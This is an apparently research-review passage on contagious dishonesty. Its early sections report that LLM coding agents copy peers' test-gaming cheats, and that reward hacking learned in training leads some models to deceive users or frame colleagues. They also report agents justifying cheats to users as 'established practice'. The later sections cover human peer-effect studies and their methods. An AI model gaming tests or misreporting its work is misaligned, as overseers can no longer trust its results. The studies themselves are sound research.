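To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to do either. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. On one programming problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without one.

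Some agents cheated without having seen another agent cheat. In that first round, 11 percent of the free agents cheated, but only the planted agent had cheated before them, so at most six of the 191 free agents in a network (3 percent) could have seen a cheat. The others probably cheated because they saw honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty. Honest work also failed in later rounds, which may explain part of the later increase in cheating.

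All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other problem that Vaid tried in the networks, but few of them had a cheating neighbor to copy. The published counts imply that four of the 12 networks got this problem and that each agent was counted in four rounds. Only the planted agents cheated, so at most 96 of the 3,055 had a cheating neighbor (six neighbors, four rounds, four networks). Zero out of up to 96 is still very different from 44 percent, and the results don't explain why cheating spread on one problem and not the other. The 2 percent figure for agents without a cheating neighbor also seems to include these networks. If it does, the contrast with 44 percent partly reflects which problem an agent got.

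### Does the habit last?

Vaid also gave agents a second problem, this time with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty.

The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes. The rates were then 39 and 32 percent, a gap within the margin of error of about 10 points for groups of 168 agents.

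The likely explanation is that the earlier cheat was still in the conversation. A language model processes the whole conversation each time it produces the next piece of text. Although the new record was empty, the conversation still contained the teammate's cheat and, usually, the agent's own copy of it. The agent's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behavior, had not changed, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. A shared record left in place would expose the new agent to the cheat again.

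### Models that don't copy, and models that do

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. It also never cheated on Ozer and Nti's contradictory programming tasks, where it had no example to copy. Every OpenAI model in Vaid's experiments cheated more after seeing a cheat, as did two small open models.

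It would be easy to conclude that Claude models resist bad examples and GPT models don't. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the reverse with other versions. They trained two small open models to cheat a flawed grading program, and then showed 14 other models some of the resulting code. The examples came from different problems, so a model had to recognize the trick and apply it to its own task. One trick looked like ordinary setup for running tests. The other had no visible connection to solving the problem. These are the rates of copying after ten examples, for seven of the models:

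| Model shown the cheats | Trick resembling test setup | Unrelated trick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 was less resistant than this suggests. When its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it cheated in about 25 percent of cases with the first trick. Weak models mostly copied nothing, perhaps because they could not work out how the trick worked, so a low cheating rate does not always indicate honesty.

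The two sets of results may not conflict. Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7, and it would not be surprising if Opus 5.5 copied even less. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule and an approved way to give up, although the OpenAI models had both and still cheated. The versions and tasks differ too much to rank the developers. A cheat's appearance also mattered. With Opus 4.7, the trick that resembled normal test setup spread more than four times as often as the other.

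Hu and colleagues also worked out when a cheat should spread and when it should die out. Suppose each agent reads k submissions that passed the grading program, and a small share x of passing work consists of cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is then about kx. Call θ the probability that an agent who sees one cheat produces a working copy, and u the probability that an agent who sees none passes with ordinary work. About kxθ of the next agents' attempts will be passing cheats and about u will be passing honest work, so the new share of cheats is roughly

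(kθ/u) × x.

Cheating grows if kθ/u is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Suppose agents read five submissions and copy a lone cheat one time in ten. If they can solve 80 percent of problems honestly, kθ/u is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and the share of cheats shrinks with each step. If they can solve only 20 percent, kθ/u is 2.5, and the share more than doubles.

Hard problems favor cheating because few honest solutions pass and dilute it. Vaid's task was close to the worst case because no honest code could pass. Hu and colleagues found that, across the full range of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as work passed from agent to agent, but on hard problems several models kept cheating after the original agent trained to cheat had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one trick became more common along the chain as successive agents added comments justifying it more and more persuasively.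 When an agent had to combine the work of four others into one submission, it almost never kept the cheat if an honest solution had also passed.

Advice spread cheating as well. In another setup, the trained cheaters wrote plans in ordinary language and other agents turned them into code. The coding agents almost never cheated when the plans came from a model that hadn't been trained to cheat. When the plans came from a trained cheater, every model tested cheated on some problems. The rate ranged from about 2 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 41 percent for Llama 3.3 70B when planner and coder could both revise their work. These coding agents are the closest parallel to Ruth, because they, like her, had seen nobody cheat.

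Separate reviewing agents blocked most of the cheats, but they also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the grading program, so a pass apparently misleads reviewers much as it misleads teammates.

### Outside programming

An agent doesn't need to learn a technique to break the rule in a purchasing task, so another agent's example can only influence it by changing what seems normal or safe. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*) had 12 models choose a supplier for a simulated company. A regulation covered large purchases, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Some agents also read that a peer had broken the regulation and either been fined or escaped an audit.

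Reading that a peer had been fined greatly increased compliance in several models. When the penalty was small and unlikely to be enforced, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent after it read about the fine, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 12 to 80 percent. Reading that a peer had escaped punishment clearly lowered compliance in only two of the 12 models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

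Unpunished rule-breaking therefore had a much weaker influence here than an accepted cheat had in Vaid's experiments, perhaps partly because the agents had no method to learn. But Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination only 25 times, so the margin of error is about 10 points for percentages near 0 or 100 and up to 20 for others. Models that already broke the rule most of the time also had little room to get worse. The strong response to fines fits the perceived-risk explanation of human cheating.

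In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave four models personality questionnaires before and after games in which three players could cooperate or exploit one another. In some games, one opponent was instructed to lie and win by any means. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 17 percentage points more of the statements typical of psychopathy after games with ordinary players than before, and with 35 points more after games that included the malicious player. For DeepSeek V3.2, the increases were 9 and 16 points. Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS changed by no more than 2 points in either case. The questionnaires may not show how the models would act, since Ozer and Nti found that models' answers about shortcuts predicted their behavior poorly.

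### Cheating learned in training

All the copying experiments changed only the text a model was given, whereas training changes the model's weights. If a developer rewards a model for passing tests and cheating earns the reward, the model can learn to cheat and keep cheating in later conversations, even when they contain no examples of it.

Training a model this way could teach it to misbehave more broadly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of Britain's AI Security Institute used open models to try to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In that experiment, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Many of the open models learned to cheat reliably, but their wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one test, where a model can frame a human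 colleague to increase its own influence, a small Olmo model did so in 65 percent of trials after one training run and 39 percent after another. Its rates on the other tests stayed at 10 percent or below. GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model, hardly changed in one setup and became better behaved in another.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, built in the same way as Vaid's. The model became more willing to deceive users, help with misuse and frame a colleague, but only in runs where it learned to cheat.

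They prevented most of this by stating in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores for other misconduct stayed close to those of models that had not learned to cheat. A plausible reason is that a model rewarded for a permitted act gets no practice in defying its instructions. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, permission made agents cheat more on the task at hand. The remedy also did not always work in training. When Jose and Stastny conveyed the same message through thousands of artificial documents before training, the model described cheating favorably and then became more misaligned than with no message at all. Jose and Stastny also report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the permissive instructions in their own models.

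These results suggest that accepted cheats could have a lasting influence. Developers might train later models on the records of agent teams, and if those records include cheats labeled "accepted", a cheat that one agent copied briefly could become part of a later model's ordinary behavior. Vaid leaves this question open, and neither training experiment tested it, because the models in both learned from rewards for their own cheating rather than from other agents' examples.

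### What carries over to people

When 94 percent of Luna agents cheat after seeing an example of cheating, the figure measures how often one model responds that way to one kind of text. It is closer to one person's habit than to the share of a population that cheats, so it can't be applied directly to people. People differ from one another much more than copies of a model do, and in Rennes some people never lied, whatever they learned about the others.

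The situations also differ. Vaid's agents could not succeed honestly, had no reputation to protect and kept no money. Daniel can be paid for an honest claim, and he would be embarrassed if a colleague found out he had cheated. A good part of the copying among agents also seems to happen because an example shows them how to cheat. Daniel doesn't need Ruth to show him how to invent a taxi ride, so her example has less to offer him.

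The distinction between an act and its approval is more useful. In most human experiments, participants who saw someone cheat also saw that it had worked, so they were exposed to both influences at once. Vaid separated the two by changing a label and keeping the cheat the same. An experimenter could do this with people by showing everyone Ruth's claim and telling only some of them that the company had paid it. The agents' results give a reason to expect that knowing about the payment would influence people, and that a colleague's warning would then have less effect. They aren't evidence that people respond this way, because only agents were tested.

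## How can influence be told apart from resemblance, and what do field studies find?

Vaid could decide what each agent saw before it acted. Researchers who study schools and workplaces rarely have that control, and their subjects usually already know each other.

Suppose two friends, Nina and Omar, both cheat on the same chemistry exam. Nina may have influenced Omar, who had watched her get away with cheating a month earlier. They may instead have become friends because neither cares much about school rules, an explanation researchers call selection. Or their teacher may leave the room during exams, which tempts the whole class.

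Moving Nina to another school before the exam would stop Omar from cheating only if she influenced him. But a researcher who arrives after the exam sees only that two friends both cheated.

Watching the pair over time doesn't solve the problem, as Shalizi and Thomas showed in 2011. Even if Nina cheats in March and Omar in April, she may not have influenced him. If they became friends because they share a disregard for rules, her cheating is evidence of that shared attitude, so it helps predict his, even if he never learns what she did. Adjusting for age, grades and other recorded traits helps only if those traits capture whatever made them friends.

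### A model of group influence

A peer effect is the causal influence of a group's behavior or traits on one of its members. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analyzed when data on behavior can reveal such effects. The paper's main model is known as the linear-in-means model because a person's behavior depends on group averages, or means, in a straight-line way. In simplified notation, it is

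yᵢ = α + βȳ + γxᵢ + δx̄ + c + εᵢ

where

- yᵢ is the behavior of person i, such as how often a student cheats
- ȳ is the average behavior in that person's group
- xᵢ is a trait the person had before joining, such as having cheated at a previous school
- x̄ is the average of that trait in the group
- c is anything else that the members of this group have in common
- εᵢ is everything else that affects person i
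- α is the baseline level of the behavior
- β, γ and δ are numbers that measure how strongly ȳ, xᵢ and x̄ affect behavior.

If Omar cheats more because his classmates are cheating, that is an endogenous effect, measured by β, and it is the only one of the three effects that corresponds to contagion. If he cheats because his classmates are strong students and he is afraid of falling behind, that is a contextual effect, measured by δ. He is responding to their traits, whatever they do in the exam. Correlated effects, represented by c, involve no influence between classmates. They include the effects of the lax teacher and of selection, since a class may attract students who care little about rules. They also include common-source exposure, as when many employees consult the same chatbot.

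### Why group averages can't separate the two kinds of influence

Suppose a researcher has somehow ruled out all correlated effects, so c is zero. In a large group, individual quirks cancel out, and averaging the equation over all members gives

ȳ = α + βȳ + γx̄ + δx̄.

Solving for ȳ gives

ȳ = [α + (γ + δ)x̄] / (1 − β).

Substituting this into the original equation gives

yᵢ = α/(1 − β) + γxᵢ + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)]x̄ + εᵢ.

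The group's average behavior no longer appears in the equation because the group's average trait determines it. The researcher can estimate γ by comparing members of the same group, and the number in front of x̄ by comparing groups, but that second number mixes β and δ.

For example, suppose that both numbers are 0.2. If β is 0.5 and δ is zero, the number in front of x̄ is (0.5 × 0.2)/0.5, or 0.2. If β is zero and δ is 0.2, it is also 0.2. Students copy one another's cheating in the first case but not in the second. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same behavior. The researcher still learns that some kind of social influence exists, provided that c really is zero.

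Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. A group influences its members, but its average behavior also partly reflects their own. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their mirror image move together can't tell which controls the other.

The problem is worse when researchers don't know whose behavior people respond to. In the working-paper version, Manski (1991) showed that researchers can't work this out from data on behavior alone. Omar might compare himself with his class, his football team or his cousins, and a researcher who picks the wrong group can still find a model that fits the data.

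### The social multiplier

The distinction matters because only endogenous effects feed on themselves. Suppose a school stops supervising its exams, and that cheating would rise by 4 percentage points if students ignored one another. If β is 0.5, students respond to those 4 points with another 2, then to those 2 with another 1, and so on. The total approaches 8 points. For any direct change D, the sum is

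D(1 + β + β² + β³ + …) = D/(1 − β).

The social multiplier is the total change in a group's behavior divided by the change that would occur if members did not influence one another. In this model it is 1/(1 − β), or 2 in the example. If students responded only to one another's traits, cheating would rise by just 4 points, because the lack of supervision doesn't change what anyone did at a previous school.

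| β | Social multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

When β is high, a small error in it greatly changes the multiplier. The formula also assumes that β is below 1, that the rounds of influence continue indefinitely, and that each additional cheater has the same effect. In a real class, the rounds end when the students graduate, and the effect can't stay constant because no more than 100 percent of students can cheat.

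### Ways to separate them, and what each one assumes

When a university assigns roommates by lottery, any resemblance between them can't be explained by their having chosen each other. *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating* (Carrell, Malmstrom and West, 2008) cites a study by Kremer and Levy in which men got lower grades if their assigned roommates had been drinkers before college. Since the drinking came before the two met, it can't be a response to the roommate. The method assumes that the lottery was fair and that being assigned a drinker didn't coincide with some shared circumstance, such as a noisy building. It doesn't separate β from δ, because a drinker might affect a roommate by drinking or through some other trait.

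Even estimates from such settings can fail when someone acts on them. In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West used estimated peer effects to group freshmen at the US Air Force Academy in a way that was supposed to help the weakest students. Those students did worse than similar students in ordinary groups. Students in the designed groups had split into separate circles, so the intended mixing did not happen.

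Another remedy is an instrument, something that changes the behavior of a person's peers but can't affect that person in any other way. Carrell and his coauthors describe a study by Figlio based on boys' names. Boys with names more often given to girls get into more trouble at school, so a class that happens to include one has more disruption for a reason unrelated to the other students. Dividing the name's effect on classmates by its effect on disruption gives the effect of disruption on classmates. This works only if the name affects classmates solely through the boy's behavior, which researchers can't prove from the data.

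Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009) showed that friendship networks can provide an instrument. Suppose Omar is friends with Nina, and Nina is friends with Priya, whom Omar doesn't know. If Priya's history of cheating predicts what Omar does, the influence must have passed through Nina's behavior, because Priya's traits are not among those of Omar's own friends. This separates β from δ, but not in a group where everyone influences everyone else, since nobody there is only a friend of a friend. Cohen-Cole (2004) found a related solution for people who respond to more than one group. The network method requires an accurate list of friendships. It also assumes that people did not choose friends for hidden reasons that affect their conduct, which is a strong assumption given Shalizi and Thomas's argument.

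Researchers can also study people whose peers suddenly change because somebody moves or two firms merge. The newcomers' past conduct can't be a response to people they had not yet met. Comparing people who got dishonest newcomers with people who got honest ones is fair only if both groups' conduct would have changed in the same way without the newcomers.

### How peer effects can appear from nothing

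Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, warns that popular methods can find peer effects where there are none. One problem is that chance alone produces little variation between large groups. If a school divides 1,000 students into four groups at random, all four will have nearly the same share of students who have cheated before. Instruments based on such small differences are weak, which biases the results.

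Measurement error is a less obvious problem. Researchers often estimate a social multiplier by comparing the slope of the relationship between a trait and behavior across groups with the slope across individuals. In *The Social Multiplier*, Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman argue that influence between people makes the group slope steeper. But Angrist points out that measurement error and other causes unrelated to influence can also make it steeper.

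In an invented example, no student influences another. Half of all students cheated in high school, and they have a 30 percent chance of cheating in college, compared with 10 percent for the rest. In a survey, 15 percent of each group give the wrong answer about whether they cheated in high school. Of those who say they did, 27 percent cheat in college, compared with 13 percent of those who say they didn't. The survey therefore shows a gap of 14 percentage points between individuals who report cheating and those who deny it, smaller than the true gap of 20, because wrong answers put some students in the wrong group.

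If 40 percent of students at one college and 60 percent at another really cheated in high school, the wrong answers move the reported shares closer together, to 43 and 57 percent. The college cheating rates are 18 and 22 percent. A 14-point difference in reported high school cheating thus goes with a 4-point difference in college cheating, or about 29 points for a difference of 100. Since 29 is about twice 14, a researcher would report a social multiplier of 2 even though the students had no effect on one another.

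Angrist is most convinced by studies that change who people's peers are in ways unrelated to the people themselves. The journal version, *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2014), concludes that such studies have mostly found little of social significance. This conclusion covers peer effects in general, and few of the studies were about dishonesty.

### Cheating at three military academies

The best-known estimate of a social multiplier for cheating comes from Carrell and colleagues. They analyzed an anonymous mail survey of 2,060 graduates of the US Air Force, Army and Naval academies, from the classes of 1959 to 2002. About 17 percent admitted to academic cheating at their academy and 53 percent to cheating in high school.

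The researchers sorted respondents into 33 groups, one for each block of four graduating classes at each academy. They used the share of a person's group who had cheated in high school as an instrument for the share who cheated at the academy. They estimated that each additional cheater at an academy produced 0.61 to 0.75 others. The lower figure comes from an analysis that allows for changes over time across all three academies and for a separate trend at each.

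Putting these figures into 1/(1 − β) gives multipliers of 2.57 and 3.93, which Carrell and colleagues summarize as "approximately three". They also say that one additional cheat eventually creates roughly three new ones, but a multiplier of three includes the original cheat, so only two are new.

The researchers call the multiplier a long-run upper bound because it assumes that each new cheat creates more, without end. But it is an upper bound only if the β estimate of 0.61 is right. The margin of error runs from about 0.39 to 0.83, which corresponds to multipliers from 1.6 to 5.9.

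The reflection problem also remains. The instrument works only if classmates' cheating in high school affects a cadet solely through their cheating at the academy. But those classmates might influence the cadet in other ways, such as by being unwilling to report a violation. In the analysis with time trends, γ is 0.128 and the coefficient on x̄ is 0.199. If δ is zero, β is 0.61 and the multiplier is about 2.6. If β is zero, δ is 0.199 and there is no multiplier. Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these cases apart and that the truth is probably a mixture.

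### Can the survey support the estimate?

The answers about cheating come from memory, sometimes decades later, so Carrell and colleagues checked them in two ways. At one academy, official honor cases rose and fell with the amount of cheating that graduates admitted, and there was roughly one case for every three people who admitted cheating. When the researchers surveyed earlier classes again in 2004, the average answers had changed detectably in only two of 30 groups.

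These checks suggest that the group averages are informative, but they don't show that individual answers are accurate, and errors in individual answers can produce a false multiplier. By the reasoning in the invented example, if about 19 percent of people answered the high school question wrongly and groups were large, the method would give a β of 0.61 even with no influence. The actual groups averaged only 62 respondents, which adds noise that lowers the estimate, so errors would have to be somewhat more common to produce the same β. Nobody knows the real error rate, but the question counted someone who had passed on answers once as a cheat, so a fifth or more of the answers could be wrong.

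Graduates of some periods may also be more willing to admit cheating, so they would report more of it both in high school and at the academy. That would look like peer influence, and the instrument can't correct for it because both measures come from the same questionnaire.

Only 42 percent of those surveyed replied, and graduates from the top quarter of their class were overrepresented. These graduates admitted less cheating than those from the bottom quarter (13 percent compared with 23). When the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, the coefficient on x̄ rose from 0.199 to 0.363. They took this to suggest that the original estimate was, if anything, too low, but it also shows how much the result depends on who replied.

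The four-year blocks only roughly show which cadets knew each other. They group the class of 1966 with the class of 1963, which it overlapped with for one year, but not with the class of 1967, which it overlapped with for three. Each block contained several thousand cadets, most of whom would hardly have known one another. The estimate therefore describes an academy's general culture over several years more than the influence of friends, and anything else that changed at one academy in those years could affect it.

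Selection is also a concern. If applicants had ended up at the three academies by chance, a cadet's own high school cheating would be unrelated to that of the rest of the group. The two were clearly related in the earliest four blocks. In the later seven, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant, but the margin of error was so wide that it could have been as strong as before. *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects* (Caeyers and Fafchamps) shows that tests of this kind are also biased downward. People can't be their own peers, so under random assignment someone who cheated will have slightly fewer cheaters among the others, which makes a positive link stronger evidence of selection than it appears.

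The main estimates change little when Carrell and colleagues leave out the early blocks, which makes selection less of a concern. The study makes it plausible that cadets' honesty depends on the people around them, but a multiplier of three is too uncertain to treat as established.

### Financial advisors who got new coworkers

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied misconduct by US financial advisors. They used regulatory records of customer complaints, counting only those that ended in a substantial settlement or a ruling against the advisor. Common complaints involve unsuitable investments, trades without permission, and excessive trading to earn commissions.

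Dishonest advisors tend to work together, so the researchers studied mergers, which gave advisors coworkers they had not chosen. In the paper's example, one firm buys another, and the merger combines their two Atlanta offices and their two Boston offices. Only the acquired firm's Atlanta advisors have a history of misconduct, so only the buyer's Atlanta advisors get new colleagues with a bad record. If misconduct then rises more among the buyer's Atlanta advisors than among its Boston advisors, the firm's pay scheme and its decision to merge can't explain the difference, because both offices share them.

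Advisors whose new coworkers had a history of misconduct were 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct themselves. In an earlier draft of the study (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015), 1.8 percent of advisors committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, so the increase is roughly 0.6 percentage points. Most advisors with dishonest new colleagues had no recorded misconduct.

The newcomers' record predates the merger, so the advisors they later joined could not have caused it. This avoids one part of the reflection problem, but the study still can't separate β from δ. A newcomer with a bad record may influence colleagues by continuing to cheat, or by bringing an aggressive sales style that breaks no rule.

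The draft, which analyzes 483 mergers, tests several other explanations. The researchers randomly reassigned advisors to offices within their merged firm 5,000 times, and no random assignment produced an effect even half as large as the real one. This rules out coincidence but not differences between offices, because the reassignment also breaks any link between advisors and their city. The effect remained when the researchers compared offices of the same firm in the same county, which better accounts for those differences.

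Lax supervisors don't seem to explain the result either, because it hardly changed when the researchers left supervisors out. Lax rules at the buyer's offices also seem an unlikely cause. They should have affected people from the bought firm, who usually move into those offices after a merger, and not the buyer's own advisors, but the effect was about as large for both groups.

The tests don't exclude two other explanations, though neither seems likely to account for the whole effect. Merged offices may share clients or products as well as staff, and a risky product could lead to complaints against everyone who sells it. Complaints also measure only detected misconduct, so recorded cases could rise without any change in conduct if one advisor's victims tell other clients how to complain.

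*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), a summary for managers, adds that each case of misconduct leads on average to another 0.59 cases through peer effects, a multiplier of 1.59. The 37 percent increase comes from directly comparing similar advisors. The multiplier is less certain because it also depends on an assumption about how influence continues from one advisor to the next.

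### Teachers who break the grading rules

People may also copy someone in authority. Lavy and Shayo (2026), in *When Teachers Break the Rules*, examined about 3.7 million exams taken by 362,000 Israeli high school students around 2000. A student's final grade in a subject is normally the average of a school grade and a national exam score. The education ministry penalizes schools whose grades differ greatly from the national scores.

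Lavy and Shayo counted teachers as breaking the rules if, in the previous year, the school's average grade in a subject was at least 10 points above or below its average score on the national exam. They then looked at how often officials disqualified students from the national exam for cheating. By comparing the same student's exams in different subjects, they ruled out the explanation that some students are more dishonest or that proctors watch them more closely.

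Officials disqualified about 0.5 percent of all exams. The rate was about 0.25 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly half, where teachers had graded too harshly, but no different on average where they had graded too generously. If students simply learned from their teachers that rules don't matter, both kinds of rule-breaking should have led to more cheating.

Lavy and Shayo attribute the difference to reciprocity. Students may retaliate against teachers who treat them unfairly and behave better for teachers who favor them, which offsets any tendency to copy. As evidence, they compare close-knit towns, where the four most common surnames covered more than half of the population, with other communities. In the close-knit towns, generous grading was associated with a fall in disqualifications of 0.8 percentage points, and harsh grading with a rise of 2.4. Elsewhere, both were associated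 with small increases. The figures for the close-knit towns come from only about 9,000 students and have wide margins of error.

A simpler explanation, that cheating persists in certain subjects at certain schools, could produce much the same pattern. Suppose students at one school regularly cheat on the national physics exam and officials catch only some of them. Cheating raises their national scores, so the physics teacher's honest grades look too harsh by comparison. If the next year's students also cheat, apparently harsh grading will predict cheating, although the teacher did nothing wrong. Where cheating is rare, national scores are lower and the same grades look generous. This would link harsh grading to more cheating and generous grading to less, as in the close-knit towns. If cheating persists in a subject, neither using the previous year's grades nor comparing a student's different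 subjects removes the problem.

It is also unclear how much rule-breaking the students could see. About 21 percent of exams came from subjects where school grades were at least 10 points too high, but the ministry penalized generous grading only above 20 points, and just 3 percent of exams exceeded that threshold. Many students would have seen the grading as kind, not as a violation of the rules. The study is therefore weak evidence that dishonesty spreads from teachers to students.

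Public officials can also set a bad example. Lavy and Shayo cite Ajzenman (2021), who found more cheating on school tests in Mexico after revelations of local corruption, and Gulino and Masera (2023), who found more theft at Italian supermarket checkouts after corruption scandals. In both cases, many people learned of the same scandal at once. If the scandals caused the increases, then one widely known example can affect many people, but the findings don't show whether those people then influenced one another.

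### Which estimates deserve the most weight?

The merger study is the most credible of these field studies. The advisors did not choose their new coworkers, the records of those coworkers' misconduct predate the merger, and the evidence comes from regulators rather than people's memories. It also involves real fraud by professionals, so it complements laboratory games about small lies. The academy survey shares only the first of these strengths, and only in part, since cadets had limited control over who their classmates were. The teacher study has far more data than either, but cheating itself may distort its measure of harsh grading, and more data can't correct that.

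The estimated multiplier is about 2.6 to 3.9 in the academy survey and about 1.6 in the merger study. It would be only about 1.1 if people responded to a group's average as weakly as participants in Isler and Gächter's online number game responded to one stranger.

The estimates are smaller where the researchers had better control over who was exposed to whom, which may be because weaker methods count some resemblance as influence. But close colleagues may also influence each other more than strangers on a screen do, and cadets who live together for four years may influence each other most. With only three estimates, each of a different kind of dishonesty, we can't tell which explanation is right.

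## Could AI outputs change honesty across a whole population?

Many other employees may get the excuse that Ruth's chatbot gave her, and each of them may have a Daniel at the next desk. If so, AI outputs could make even people who never use AI less honest. The argument for this has four premises:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes excuse or display rule-breaking | Partly measured: tests show it, but there is no published count from everyday use |
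| Many people meet such outputs | Assumed |
| Some of these people act on them | Measured, but only for small lies and with old models |
| Others see those people's acts and copy them | Partly measured: people copy people, but no experiment has followed a lie that began with an AI output |

AI agents sometimes offer excuses for their dishonest acts. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), some programming agents received a message from a teammate supporting cheating, while others had a silent teammate. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7 percent (38 of 278) of those that received the message described the act as normal or common practice, compared with 3.4 percent (9 of 264) of those with a silent teammate. One told its user that it was "following the team's established practice". A person who reads such a report sees both a broken rule and a claim that breaking it is normal,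 but nobody has tested whether this makes readers less honest.

### A rough estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that people receive dishonest AI advice before 10 percent of the decisions in which they could gain by lying. In the die-roll experiment, such advice raised the share of people who would claim a six whatever they rolled by about 14 percentage points. Suppose also that the social multiplier lies between 1, which means that nobody copies anyone, and 3, roughly the estimate from the military academies. Then

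rise in lying = exposure × direct effect × multiplier = 0.10 × 14 × (1 to 3) = 1.4 to 4.2 points.

If 20 in every 100 people would have lied without AI, between 21 and 24 would lie with it.

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, so the most uncertain one matters most. The assumed multipliers differ by a factor of three. The direct effect has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be anywhere from 4 to 24, a factor of six. Exposure is little more than a guess, and 10 percent could easily be a hundred times too high:

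| Decisions preceded by dishonest AI advice | Rise in lying if nobody copies | Rise with a multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.014 points | 0.042 points |
| 1% | 0.14 points | 0.42 points |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |

In the top row, even strong copying would add fewer than one lie per 2,000 decisions.

Multiplying these numbers is risky because they come from different people and different kinds of dishonesty. In the die-roll experiment, nobody else could see the lie, so nobody could copy it, and the multiplier for such a lie is 1. The academy estimate concerns cheating that classmates could notice, but visible lies are also more dangerous to tell, so advice might produce fewer of them. Multiplying the die-roll experiment's 14 points by the academy's multiplier of 3 therefore assumes that safe, private lies spread like visible ones.

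The experimenters also chose at random who would read dishonest advice. Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot about a padded claim, and those who ask may already intend to lie. Giving an excuse to someone who would have lied anyway doesn't increase the number of liars. The academy multiplier may also partly reflect how cadets respond to their classmates' backgrounds, which a chatbot's excuse doesn't change.

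Errors in the three inputs also compound. If all the inputs were half as large as assumed, the upper estimate of 4.2 points would fall to about 0.5, and if they were all twice as large, it would rise to about 34.

### The same push in three offices

The estimate also assumes that every additional liar has the same influence. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how much can change without that assumption. In this model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model applies to any choice between two actions that depends on how many others have acted.

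Suppose three offices have 100 people each, and each person has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must pad their claims before that person does too. The average threshold is almost exactly 49.5 in each office. A chatbot then persuades one person, Ruth, to pad her claim whatever the others do, which lowers her threshold to zero. In the office in the first row, her threshold had been 2.

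| Thresholds in the office | People padding before | People padding after |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, and so on up to 99 | 1 | 100 |
| One person at 0, everyone else at 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on up to 99 | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, one person pads at the start, but nobody is willing to be second. Once Ruth pads too, the person with a threshold of 2 joins, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until the whole office is padding. In the second row, two people pad, and the other 98 won't join until 50 people are padding. In the third row, everybody was already padding, so the chatbot changes nothing. An average over the staff would not show which kind of office this is.

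Let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r. If a share r is padding now, the share in the next round is F(r), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 25. About six people end up acting when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, but nearly all of them do when it is just over 12.2. An excuse that persuades only some people could widen this variation.

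A single AI model could also trigger dishonesty in many groups at once. Suppose thresholds are evenly spread across a large population, so that 1 percent of people would act alone. Granovetter calculated that about 37 percent of randomly drawn groups of 100 would contain no such person, so nothing would happen in them. If excuses from a chatbot raised the 1 percent to 2 percent, only about 13 percent of groups would have no one to start. How far the padding then spread would still depend on the other members' thresholds.

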